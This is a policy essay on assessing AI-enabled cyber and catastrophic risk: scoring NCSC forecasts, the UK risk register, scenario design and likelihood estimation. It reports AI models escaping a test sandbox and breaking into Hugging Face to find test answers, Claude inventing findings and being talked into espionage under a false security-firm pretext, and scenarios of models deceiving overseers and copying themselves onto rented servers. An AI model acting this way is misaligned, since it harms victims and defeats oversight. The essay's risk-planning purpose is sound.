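| Stage of attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised criminals | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
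|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Tricking people and stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Making attack tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving between computers inside the network (lateral movement) | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

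The grades depended on what AI could do at the time and what each class of attacker lacked. AI could already write fluent messages without the spelling mistakes that give away many fraudulent emails, so it helped novices most with deception. It could also summarise large amounts of stolen data, which was useful to all attackers. The NCSC expected toolmaking and lateral movement to keep relying on human expertise, so any help from AI there would mostly go to attackers who were already capable. Highly capable states were a possible exception in toolmaking, because some might have enough malware to train a specialised model.

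This document was much more useful than a statement that "AI will increase cyber risk". A company worried about opportunistic criminals could see that it should start with its email and passwords. The table's main weakness is that its grades have no units. Nobody can say how many more successful attacks separate "moderate uplift" from "uplift", and one cell gives a probability while the others give a size.

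The two years ended in January 2026. The best-documented test of the table in that period is the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

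The table's grades for lateral movement matched events least well. Once the operators gave permission, Claude collected passwords and other credentials inside the victims' networks, tested which systems each would open, and mapped how those systems connected. The group could presumably have done this without AI, so the benefit was probably speed and the ability to attack many targets at once. Even so, the grade of "minimal" looks too low. The grade of "none" for less-skilled attackers also now looks too low, since Guru and colleagues' study of banned accounts found more low- and mid-skill actors using AI for work inside networks.

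The NCSC judged it highly likely that sophisticated uses of AI would be limited to attackers with good training data, expertise and resources. The campaign supports the judgement about expertise and resources, because Anthropic described a well-resourced and professionally coordinated group. But the group did not need its own training data, because it used Claude, a commercial model, with ordinary open-source tools. It got Claude to help by pretending to work for legitimate security firms.

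Other judgements are impossible to score. The NCSC said that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks, but it gave no starting figure and no way to separate AI's effect from other causes. It also said that more frequent, complex and damaging attacks would show that attackers had used AI effectively. That is a poor indicator, because attacks could increase for many other reasons, such as a new market for stolen passwords.

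The assessment also assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the two years, and the NCSC advised keeping this under review. Stating the assumption was good practice, but the NCSC defined transformative AI only as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, which does not identify an event to watch for. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in late 2024, and AISI dates its faster trend in cyber ability from then. The definition does not settle whether they were a breakthrough. If they were, the assumption had failed and readers should have stopped relying on the table a year early; otherwise, the NCSC underestimated lateral movement.

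### The May 2025 assessment and the word "unlikely"

The second assessment looked ahead to 2027. Its most testable judgement was that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" was unlikely in that period, and that skilled people would still need to be involved. "Unlikely" means a 25–35% chance on PHIA's scale. "To 2027" could mean to the start or the end of that year, so in December 2026 the period has either a few weeks or more than a year left.

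The Chinese campaign, which Anthropic detected four months after the NCSC published this judgement, was consistent with it. Human operators chose the targets and approved the move from research to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting that it had credentials that did not work. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

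The human operators did little, however. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. Removing that human review would make little difference to an organisation under attack. The NCSC's forecast was right about the campaign, but full automation may have been the wrong threshold for defenders, who needed to know when a small team could attack 30 organisations at once.

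In 2026 AISI's tests steadily weakened the NCSC's reason for thinking that skilled people would have to remain involved. Before April 2025, no model could complete the institute's expert-level tasks. A year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. It was also the first model to finish a simulated attack that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By May a later version of the model had completed AISI's simulation of an attack on industrial equipment, again in 3 of 10 attempts. As with the earlier results, neither network had active defenders.

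AISI then built a better-protected network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

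AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was responding, and, according to Thesis9, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. These conditions made the test easier than attacking a well-run company with the public version of the model. Even so, the test counts against the idea that an advanced attack needs a skilled person at every important step.

The strongest challenge to the forecast was a real intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, the company announced that an intruder had reached some of its internal data and credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end". The company did not know which model was responsible or who was behind the intrusion.

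Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it during an internal test of their hacking ability, run with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had asked the models only to solve hacking problems, but they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed most of the activity to an unreleased research model and described the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed".

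The July 2026 incident counts against the NCSC's forecast if the forecast was about whether AI could carry out an advanced attack on a real organisation from beginning to end, since it happened well within the forecast period. If the forecast was about whether a criminal or a state would mount such an attack, the incident doesn't settle it, because there was no outside attacker. The surrounding text favours this second reading, because it discusses how skilled attackers use automation. But the NCSC also wrote that skilled people "will need to remain in the loop", and the incident is good evidence that this was no longer true of the most capable models.

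A clearer case may already exist. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton writes in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that by mid-August suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous capabilities against several government organisations in an Asian country. The report gives too little detail to show whether people approved any of the steps, and in it the company also argues for faster American investment in AI for cyber operations. An assessor should look for a first-hand account before using this case to score the forecast.

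Even a clear case would not prove the NCSC wrong, because an event rated "unlikely" should still happen about three times in ten. If one analyst had given the event a 30% chance and another 70%, its happening would favour the second by only 7 to 3, which is weak evidence about who forecasts better. To judge the NCSC's use of the word, a reader would need many such forecasts. If 20 independent events each had a 30% chance, about six should happen. The chance of 12 or more would be only about 0.5%, so that many would be a good reason to doubt the forecaster.

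A forecast that was reasonable when made can become unreliable later. In May 2025 the best models had only just begun to complete expert-level tasks, and the NCSC warned in the same document that "technical surprise is likely". Repeating the 25–35% estimate in December 2026 would be much harder to justify.

### How the other judgements fared

In its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC also expected AI mostly to improve existing methods of attack rather than create new ones, and this has held up fairly well. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the Hugging Face intrusion was novel for the operator's speed and autonomy, not its techniques. It recommends familiar defences, such as using short-lived credentials and giving each account as little access as possible.

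The NCSC also expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations. Open-weight models make that expectation harder to sustain. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI also estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 to run with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model, compared with about $85 for the closed models used for comparison. A state keeps its other advantages over a criminal, but its lead in the models may be only a few months.

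| Judgement | NCSC's term | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks (2024) | Almost certain | Cannot be scored without a baseline and a way to isolate AI's effect |
| AI will give little or no help with lateral movement (2024) | None | Did not hold |
| Only attackers with good data, expertise and resources will make sophisticated use of AI (2024) | Highly likely | Held in the Chinese campaign for expertise and resources, but not for data |
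| AI will mostly improve existing techniques (2025) | Highly likely | Holding so far |
| AI will help skilled attackers find unknown flaws (2025) | Highly likely | OpenAI's models showed the ability, but evidence about attackers is thinner |
| Fully automated advanced attacks will be developed (2025) | Unlikely | Happened without an outside attacker; no well-documented hostile case |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences lag or do not change (2025) | Realistic possibility | Cannot be scored, because the NCSC did not define the lag or measure vulnerability |

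The judgements that proved wrong or became doubtful were mostly about what AI could not do or who could not use it. Judgements that attackers would do familiar things faster held up longer. Two assessments are too few to establish a rule, but an assessor should probably set the shortest time horizon for any judgement that relies on a limit of current models.

### When a judgement should expire

On June 22, 2026, the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint warning. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". One signatory was Richard Horne, chief executive of the NCSC, which only 13 months earlier had published an assessment covering the period to 2027.

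The statement does not name its assumptions or give probabilities, so it is a call to action rather than an assessment, but arithmetic supports it. Over two years, the length of cyber task a model can complete would grow eightfold at AISI's earlier doubling time of eight months, and 34-fold at the revised figure of 4.7 months. Over six months it would grow 1.7-fold or 2.4-fold, a difference that would matter much less to most decisions. A separate estimate by Lyptus Research, covered in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months, which implies about 19-fold growth over two years.

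AISI cautions that its trend is not a prediction, and longer tasks do not translate directly into more harm. But a modest error about the rate becomes a very large error by the end of a two-year horizon. This is a reason to separate a judgement's horizon, which is how far ahead it looks, from its expiry date, after which readers should stop relying on it. A judgement should expire by the end of its horizon at the latest, and sooner in a fast-moving domain.

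UK analysts already have rules that would help. The common standards in PHIA (2025) tell them to separate information from assumptions, and suggest that they say when a judgement depends on an assumption. Where appropriate, analysts should identify indicators that would change their uncertainty. They should explain how a new judgement differs from earlier ones, and state each judgement with a probability and a timeframe, in a form that events could contradict.

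The NCSC followed some of these rules better than others. It stated its main assumption in 2024 and gave most of its forecasts a probability and a period. But it did not include a table of uplift in the 2025 assessment or say which of the earlier grades had changed. A reader who had planned around "minimal" help with lateral movement could not tell whether the NCSC still stood by that grade.

For the water utility, an assessor could apply the rules like this:

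*This assessment covers attacks until December 2028. It assumes that criminals can use open-weight models as capable as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier, and that most regional utilities can run their pumps by hand. We will review it in June 2027, or within a month if an open-weight model completes a simulated attack on a well-protected network, or if any model takes control of industrial equipment in a test with active defenders. Do not rely on it after December 2027.*

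The June date comes from AISI's measurement. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one could match the models that completed Zero Energy by about the middle of 2027. AISI warns that the gap may change, so the assessment also needs indicators. Both indicators above are based on test results rather than successful attacks, so they could give a warning before the first utility lost control of its pumps.

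Somebody also has to watch for the indicators and have the authority to reopen the assessment. The day after the Zero Energy result, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that the NCSC had responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. An organisation that had listed such a result as an indicator beforehand would already have known which of its judgements to reopen.

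Not every new model should trigger a review. If the indicators are too sensitive, analysts will spend their time rewriting assessments and managers will stop reading them. A result that would not change what the utility buys, patches or rehearses can wait for the scheduled review.

### Slow and unprecedented risks

Short horizons can hide serious risks. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. Over two years the chance is about 4%, which is "remote" on PHIA's scale. Over 30 years it is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, which is a "realistic possibility". A government that made 15 two-year assessments in a row would cover the same 30 years but might never see a reason to act.

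Some protections also take longer to build than the period a short-term assessment covers. The Five Eyes statement says the timeline for AI's effect on cyber operations is months, but it also tells organisations to deal with old systems that no longer receive security updates, which could take years in a large plant. If managers wait until a short-term assessment rates the threat as likely, they will start too late.

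Analysts have no record from which to estimate unprecedented risks, so they may leave them out. The NCSC did this openly in 2024 by assuming there would be no major breakthrough. The assumption made its other judgements manageable, but it excluded the case in which readers would most have needed advice. Generous and colleagues think that studying specific threats one at a time can give a false sense of protection against much wider change, and note that governments have been reluctant to pay for defences against threats that may never materialise.

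These are good reasons to look further ahead, but they don't make distant estimates more accurate. The imaginary analyst of 2015 would have gained nothing by extending the protein trend to 2070. Because a long horizon can make a forecast of slow progress look authoritative, the analyst might have used the extended trend to argue that there was plenty of time.

The better solution is to make separate near-term and long-term assessments and use them for different decisions. The near-term one gives probabilities, names actors and expires quickly. The long-term one identifies commitments that would be hard to reverse, the assumptions behind them and the cost of keeping other options open. For the water utility, the near-term assessment might recommend taking controllers off the public internet this year. The long-term one might recommend pumps that staff can always operate by hand, because manual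 operation would help against criminals, states, faulty software and attackers nobody has thought of yet.

Combining the two in one rating would lose this information. If a threat to a submarine's concealment has a 1% chance of emerging in the next two years and perhaps a 50% chance by 2080, a single rating of "moderate" would make the navy too worried about next year's patrols and not worried enough about the design. The 50% is little more than a guess, so the far assessment should test the design both with and without the threat. If sealing the hull around today's equipment would save a little money but make later changes impossible, the navy has a reason to leave room for changes, even though nobody can say whether or when it will need them.

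## Writing scenarios that can be used

After choosing a domain, an actor and a time horizon, the assessor writes the scenario. How much detail it needs depends on how readers will use it. Analysts may want to score how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. Officials may want to know whether a plan would still work if the world changed. Emergency staff may want to rehearse a crisis.

A scenario that suits one of these purposes often suits the others badly.

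| Purpose | What the scenario needs | Does it need a probability? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score a bounded event | A clear boundary, so that people can agree whether it has happened | Yes | An attack stops a regional water utility within two years |
| Test plans against a wider future | A strong contrast with other possible futures | No | By 2030, AI has replaced most control-room staff |
| Rehearse a crisis | Realistic people, times and decisions | No, but it has to be plausible | A utility's control screens go blank at 3 a.m. on a holiday weekend |

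### How the UK scores a bounded event

The UK's National Risk Register consists mostly of bounded events. The current edition, which the government published on July 14, 2026, contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios.

Each risk has a lead department, usually the one that already deals with the subject. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (Cabinet Office, 2026) explains that this department assesses the risk's likelihood and impact using a method common to the whole register. The department scores a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk once highly unlikely extremes are set aside, rather than "flooding" in general. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. A planner can use this to work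 out how many generators or shelters an area might need.

The department then gives the scenario two scores from 1 to 5.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

As in the water example, likelihood covers two years for malicious risks and five years for all others, which makes some comparisons misleading. An attack with a 4% chance over two years and an accident with a 4% chance over five years both score 3, but the attack is about two and a half times as likely in any one year.

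The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven areas: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. A cyberattack that injured nobody could still score highly if it stopped essential services.

Expert panels, each with an independent chair, then challenge the assessment. Their members come from industry, local bodies, charities and universities. The UK government uses the panels partly to avoid groupthink. Scores change between editions. For 2026, the government raised the impact score for losing drinking water to 5 after further analysis indicated much greater effects on essential services than it had expected.

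### Where AI appears in the register

The register covers acute risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. The UK government instead lists AI as one of 26 chronic, or long-term, risks in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. The analysis gives none of them a probability, on the grounds that conventional scoring works less well for risks that are continuous and affect whole systems. This is reasonable for a subject as broad as the effects of AI on the country, because they have no clear beginning or end and nobody could say on a given date whether the risk had happened.

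The register also covers AI through its effects on other risks. At every update, departments have to provide evidence of how chronic risks such as AI affect the acute events they are responsible for. According to the government's guide, AI can automate the launch of cyberattacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled people carry them out.

The February 2026 parliamentary question about loss of control tested this arrangement. According to Parallel Parliament's record, the minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the government keeps all its scenarios under review, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has a separate AI risk register that includes loss-of-control scenarios. He neither promised nor ruled out an entry in the next edition. When that edition appeared in July, it still classified AI as a chronic risk, and the new entries described in the guide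 did not include loss of control.

Two days later, Hugging Face announced the intrusion that was later traced to OpenAI's models. By September there had been several such incidents. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, described agents that worked for hours or days with little human involvement and took consequential actions their operators had not intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself had all reported cases. None had the national impact that the register requires. But each had a clear starting point, and the Hugging Face case also had a victim and an emergency response. These features fit the government's definition of an acute risk better than its definition of a chronic one.

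Including AI in the entries for other risks works fairly well when a person uses it as a tool in an attack. The attack then has a target, a responsible department and a score, which "AI risk" on its own would lack. This approach also avoids counting the same attack as both an AI risk and a cyber risk.

However, this placement can hide how much AI adds. Each boundary on the likelihood scale is five times the one below it. If AI raised the chance of an attack from 1.2% to 4.8%, the attack would be four times as likely but would still score 3. Departments could fix this by publishing a short estimate of each malicious risk with and without AI.

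The placement is worse for unintended harm from an AI system, because the register treats it as a chronic risk and so gives local planners and businesses no worst-case scenario to prepare for. DSIT's register may contain good scenarios, but the national register is the one the government writes for these readers. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, also object that the register requires an estimate of likelihood over a short period, which excludes the kind of hard-to-anticipate events AI may cause. They regard the National Capabilities Assessment as the only current way for the UK to prepare for a sudden AI crisis. It assesses whether the government could respond to emergencies rather than how likely they are.

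An acute entry could be as specific as this: *Within two years, an AI agent that a contractor uses to maintain several water utilities disables their control systems, although nobody intended harm, and 300,000 people lose their water supply for a week.* Under the current rules, this would be a non-malicious risk with a five-year window. But AI agents change at least as quickly as malicious threats do, so the two-year window used for malicious risks would be better.

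### Testing plans against a wider future

Some decisions depend on more than one event. A department planning its workforce for 2030 needs to consider how capable AI will be, who will control it and how many people will use it. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) offers five contrasting futures for this purpose.

The office developed its method in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five factors that were highly important and highly uncertain, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 possible combinations. The team removed those that were implausible or contradicted themselves, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

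For the 2026 update, the office rewrote the evidence and separated job losses from adoption, because many people could use AI without many losing their jobs. This gave six "critical uncertainties": AI's capability, who has access to it, its security, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces, and how far countries cooperate. The scenarios follow three paths for capability.

| Scenario | AI's ability in 2030 | Main features |
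|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption; security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Wider adoption; security measures struggle to contain many harms |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | International standards keep systems mostly secure; people stay involved in most tasks |
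| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | AI does most tasks without people; profits go largely overseas |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Developers race and neglect safety; systems that don't act as intended pose severe risks |

A department is meant to consider what each future would mean for its area. It can then write more detailed versions for its own sector and see how a proposed policy would perform in each. The scenarios assume no intervention by the UK government, so that departments can add their own policies and see what difference they make.

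Suppose a water regulator plans to require every utility to be able to run its pumps by hand. In Slow Burn, utilities can do this easily because they still have experienced staff. In Open Frontier, the rule is more useful because more attacks get through. In Transformation Economy, it may fail because utilities have let those staff go. The regulator could therefore also require utilities to keep and train some experienced staff, and could do so now without knowing which scenario will occur.

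The office did not estimate how likely the scenarios are. Readers should not assume that each has a 20% chance, because the future could mix elements of several or move from one to another. Mengesha and colleagues criticise the exercise for exploring possible worlds rather than the capabilities a government would need in them. The office leaves that step to departments, so the criticism applies to any department that reads the scenarios without holding the workshop.

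A Canadian exercise applied the same approach to national security alone. In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the Canadian prime minister and cabinet, brought about 30 people to Ottawa for a day. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes three variables behind the scenarios: how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier and how close together they are.

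The workshop considered five scenarios for 2030. In "AI Stall", AI barely improves, and governments mainly need to encourage its use and strengthen their cyber defences. In "Precarious Precipice", AI is advanced and mostly obeys its users, but society as a whole becomes vulnerable and people may gradually lose their role in decisions. The other three involve superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. If several actors each controlled one, the main danger would be an extremely fast war, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend arms control. If only one actor did, the danger would be global tyranny, which calls for checks on whoever is in charge. If nobody could control it, it would threaten humanity's survival, and governments would need to stop anyone from building it.

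This shows that "superintelligence" is too broad a scenario for planning, since the response depends on whether anyone can control it and, if so, who does. The organisers chose scenarios to illuminate neglected risks, so the set contains more extreme futures than a representative one would. Three of the five scenarios include superintelligence by 2030, but that does not mean the workshop put its probability at 60%. Even in the mildest scenario, where AI stops improving in 2026, Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect the world to change enormously as organisations put existing systems to use.

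### Rehearsing a crisis

A crisis scenario should help people find out what they would be unable to do in a real emergency. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses a five-step method to examine whether the US government could detect and respond to three AI emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a powerful model, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

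1. **Identify the threat.** Here it is a powerful AI system that people can no longer control.
2. **Describe a plausible scenario.** A company's new model makes its AI research about ten times faster. Afraid of falling behind its competitors, the company lets the model do much of the research itself. Tests suggest that the model will soon be able to deceive the scientists who oversee it and break out of the company's computers. Some employees are worried, but they don't know whom in government to tell.
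3. **Work out how the government could detect the threat.** Wasil and colleagues recommend regular interviews with employees of AI companies, auditors based inside the companies and a hotline staffed by people who understand AI.
4. **Work out how the government could prevent the threat or respond to it.** This includes plans with agreed triggers, protection against theft of the model and a clear division of work between agencies.
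5. **Look for gaps.** Wasil and colleagues found, for example, that the country's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks, and they recommended formal plans and regular drills.

The worried employees matter a great deal in a rehearsal, even though they would not change a score on a risk register. Someone playing an employee has to find a telephone number, and whoever answers has to decide whether to believe the caller.

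Wasil and colleagues also list the assumptions behind their scenarios, including that AI could rapidly speed up AI research and that developers may be unable to control AI agents' goals. They acknowledge that some of the threats would be considerably less likely if all the assumptions were false. Other scenario writers should do the same.

Events in 2026 resembled parts of the scenario. The victims in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases did not learn that OpenAI's models were responsible until days later in one case and months later in the other. A drill on who would tell the government, and how soon, might have exposed this weakness in advance.

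Mengesha and colleagues suggest a similar exercise, in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. Officials would have to work out who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal power it would have to make the rental company switch the computers off. In a small pilot, the researchers rated 13 government abilities, such as coordinating agencies and containing a model, against a range of scenarios. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13, so one missing ability could make the whole response fail. The ratings were the researchers' own, and they treat the results as tentative, but the possibility is a good reason to rehearse the whole response rather than only its parts.

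In a pre-mortem, people assume that a disaster has happened and ask which decisions led to it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

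In Pazzanese's (2026) interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, defined a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on frontier AI use similar thresholds. Casper hoped the work would help prevent such an attack or, failing that, help people learn from it quickly enough to prevent another.

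Falsifiable predictions are a valuable addition to a scenario, because a story about a crisis can't be proved wrong. For example, Casper expects the model behind a very large attack to be either open-weight or closed but poorly safeguarded. An attack using a well-safeguarded closed model would contradict this. But after such an attack, nearly everyone would call the safeguards poor, so someone has to define adequate safeguards beforehand. A prediction about the first major attack also can't be scored until the attack has happened, so it can't replace an indicator that gives a warning.

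The choice of attacks also limits the exercise. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urged AI companies to treat conventional attacks as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Recent attacks lend this some support. The UK's guide describes terrorists using vehicles, knives, explosives and fire. A police force that rehearsed only an AI-assisted epidemic would be unprepared for most of the attacks it faces.

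### When detail misleads

Adding a detail to a scenario can never make it more likely, because every event that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. Yet an attack that stops a water utility can seem more probable when the story also includes a heatwave, a careless supplier and an exhausted engineer. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Suppose there is a 4% chance that an attack stops a regional water utility within two years. An assessor makes the scenario more vivid by adding that the attackers are criminals (true of 60% of such attacks), that they get in through a supplier (40%), that it happens in summer (25%) and that the water stays off for more than a week (30%). If these details are independent, the chance of the full scenario is 4% × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.3, or about 0.07%. In this invented example, the added details lower the scenario's score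 on the UK's likelihood scale from 3 to 1, although the danger to the utility has not changed.

A minister may therefore worry too much after reading the vivid version, or too little after seeing only the score. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, even the most probable scenario is unlikely to happen exactly as written, so spending a lot of money on one scenario is unwise.

To fix this, the assessor should separate the event being scored from the story, and include a detail in the event only if changing it would change what somebody does. The length of the outage stays because it determines how many tankers the area needs. The supplier can be left out if the emergency planner would respond the same way to any break-in, but should stay if the reader writes the utility's contracts. The story can then follow as an illustration, with a note that it is one of many ways the event could happen.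 Its vivid details are useful in a rehearsal, as long as nobody gives the story the event's probability.

### Scenarios that copy the last incident

Scenario writers naturally begin with what has already happened. In the UK's 2026 register, the government added a "digital resilience failure" after the global IT outage of July 2024, added an attack on water infrastructure after reported attacks on the sector, and revised its power-cut scenario after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. These changes are sensible, since an event that has happened once is clearly possible, but the register could become a list of things that have already gone wrong.

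In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They consider it especially serious for frontier AI because analysts haven't thought of many of the possible harms, let alone seen them. They propose systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios so that analysts have something they could assign probabilities to.

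In the mid-2000s, a few years after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States government used 15 national planning scenarios to decide which emergency capabilities the country needed. Twelve of the scenarios involved terrorism. According to Mengesha and colleagues, this skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorism, and the scenarios continued to shape that list long after the threats had changed.

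They address this by choosing the dimensions first and then writing a scenario for every combination. For cyber risks, they ask whether anyone intends the harm, whether a person approves the harmful action or the AI acts alone, and whether a few actors or many have access to the technology. Three questions with two answers each give eight scenarios. For the water utility, the first two questions alone produce a useful range.

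| | A person approves the harmful step | The AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone intends harm** | Criminals use a model's advice to attack the control system | Criminals set AI agents to attack many utilities at once |
| **Nobody intends harm** | An operator accepts a model's wrong advice on chlorine | A maintenance agent switches off a safeguard |

The Mexican intrusion belongs in the top row. An assessor who started from that case and changed only the details might never have considered the scenarios in the bottom row, where network defences would help little.

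This method does not remove bias, because somebody still has to choose the dimensions. If nobody asks whether several utilities share a supplier, the scenarios may all omit that possibility. But readers can see which dimensions the assessor chose and object to them, which is hard to do with a scenario that just came to mind. Chance can also help. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* suggests that organisations pick several long-term risks at random and write scenarios that combine them. In one of its examples, which combines AI, cyber threats and skills shortages, attacks with AI-designed ransomware increase and firms can't hire enough people to defend themselves. This scenario is too vague to score, but it might lead a utility to ask who would run its defences if two key people left.

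### A worst case mistaken for a forecast

A reasonable worst case helps planners decide how much to prepare. UKHSA, the UK's health security agency, says its worst-case scenarios are "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". People can easily forget this once a scenario has a number beside it. They may also assume that a low likelihood score for the worst case applies to the whole type of risk. Minor attacks on a water supply could happen every year even if the chance of one stopping it for months is 0.5%.

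A more serious mistake is to prepare for only one form of a disaster. From 2008 to 2020, pandemic influenza was at the top of the UK's register. In an older edition of the register, the Cabinet Office assumed that a plan for influenza would overlap considerably with a plan for other diseases that spread easily through the air. COVID-19 did spread that way, but people without symptoms could also pass it on, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that preparations which had not anticipated this were ineffective.

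The government has since replaced the influenza scenario with a more generic one, and its planning now covers all five routes by which diseases spread. This was better than replacing influenza with COVID-19. The current scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill, and the guide says the true share could be higher or lower.

A generic scenario can become too vague to plan with, however, so several specific ones may be more useful. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* reached this conclusion after reviewing the method behind the 2019 national assessment. It recommended considering a range of scenarios for each risk to help planners identify the different kinds of response they might need. It also recommended giving less weight to likelihood and more to impact and preparedness, and using "red teams" to find faults in plans.

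The scenarios in such a range should differ in kind as well as size. The water utility would need tankers for either a two-day or a two-week outage, but more of them for the longer one. If an attacker or a faulty AI system instead altered the treatment process, the taps would keep running but the water would be unsafe. The utility would then need rapid testing and a way to warn every household before anyone drinks the water, and a plan for the longest possible outage might include neither.

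## Estimating likelihood and harm

A scenario can have a clear actor, target, method and result while its likelihood remains unknown. An official deciding whether to fund protection against it needs rough estimates of how likely it is, how much harm it would do, and how much AI adds to both. Too few attacks have clearly depended on AI for analysts to make these estimates by counting past cases, so they have to build them from smaller parts.

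### A six-step method

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe six steps for estimating likelihood and harm. They borrowed many of the techniques from industries such as nuclear power, where serious accidents are also rare. They intend the method for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control of AI, and do not claim that it works for gradual effects such as job losses.

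The analyst first chooses an actor, a target and a vector (the type of attack). Combining existing lists of all three gave 560 combinations. Murray and colleagues removed the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded defence site, and favoured types of attack common in the past.

The second step is to break each scenario into four quantities: the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Multiplying them gives the expected damage per year. The analyst usually has to break down the chance of success further, because an attacker has to get through several stages. If every stage is necessary, the analyst multiplies the chances of passing each one, given that the attacker has passed the earlier ones. If any one of several routes is enough, the analyst works out the chance that at least one succeeds. For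 example, a group with a 12% chance of getting in through a deceptive email and an independent 9% chance through an unpatched device has about a 20% chance of getting in, or 1 − (0.88 × 0.91).

Analysts have to decide how finely to divide the attack into stages. Small stages are easier to estimate and show where a defence would help most. But a detailed list of stages may leave out a route that an expert would have allowed for when judging the attack as a whole. Experts may also picture different methods at different stages, so that the combined figure doesn't describe any attack that could happen.

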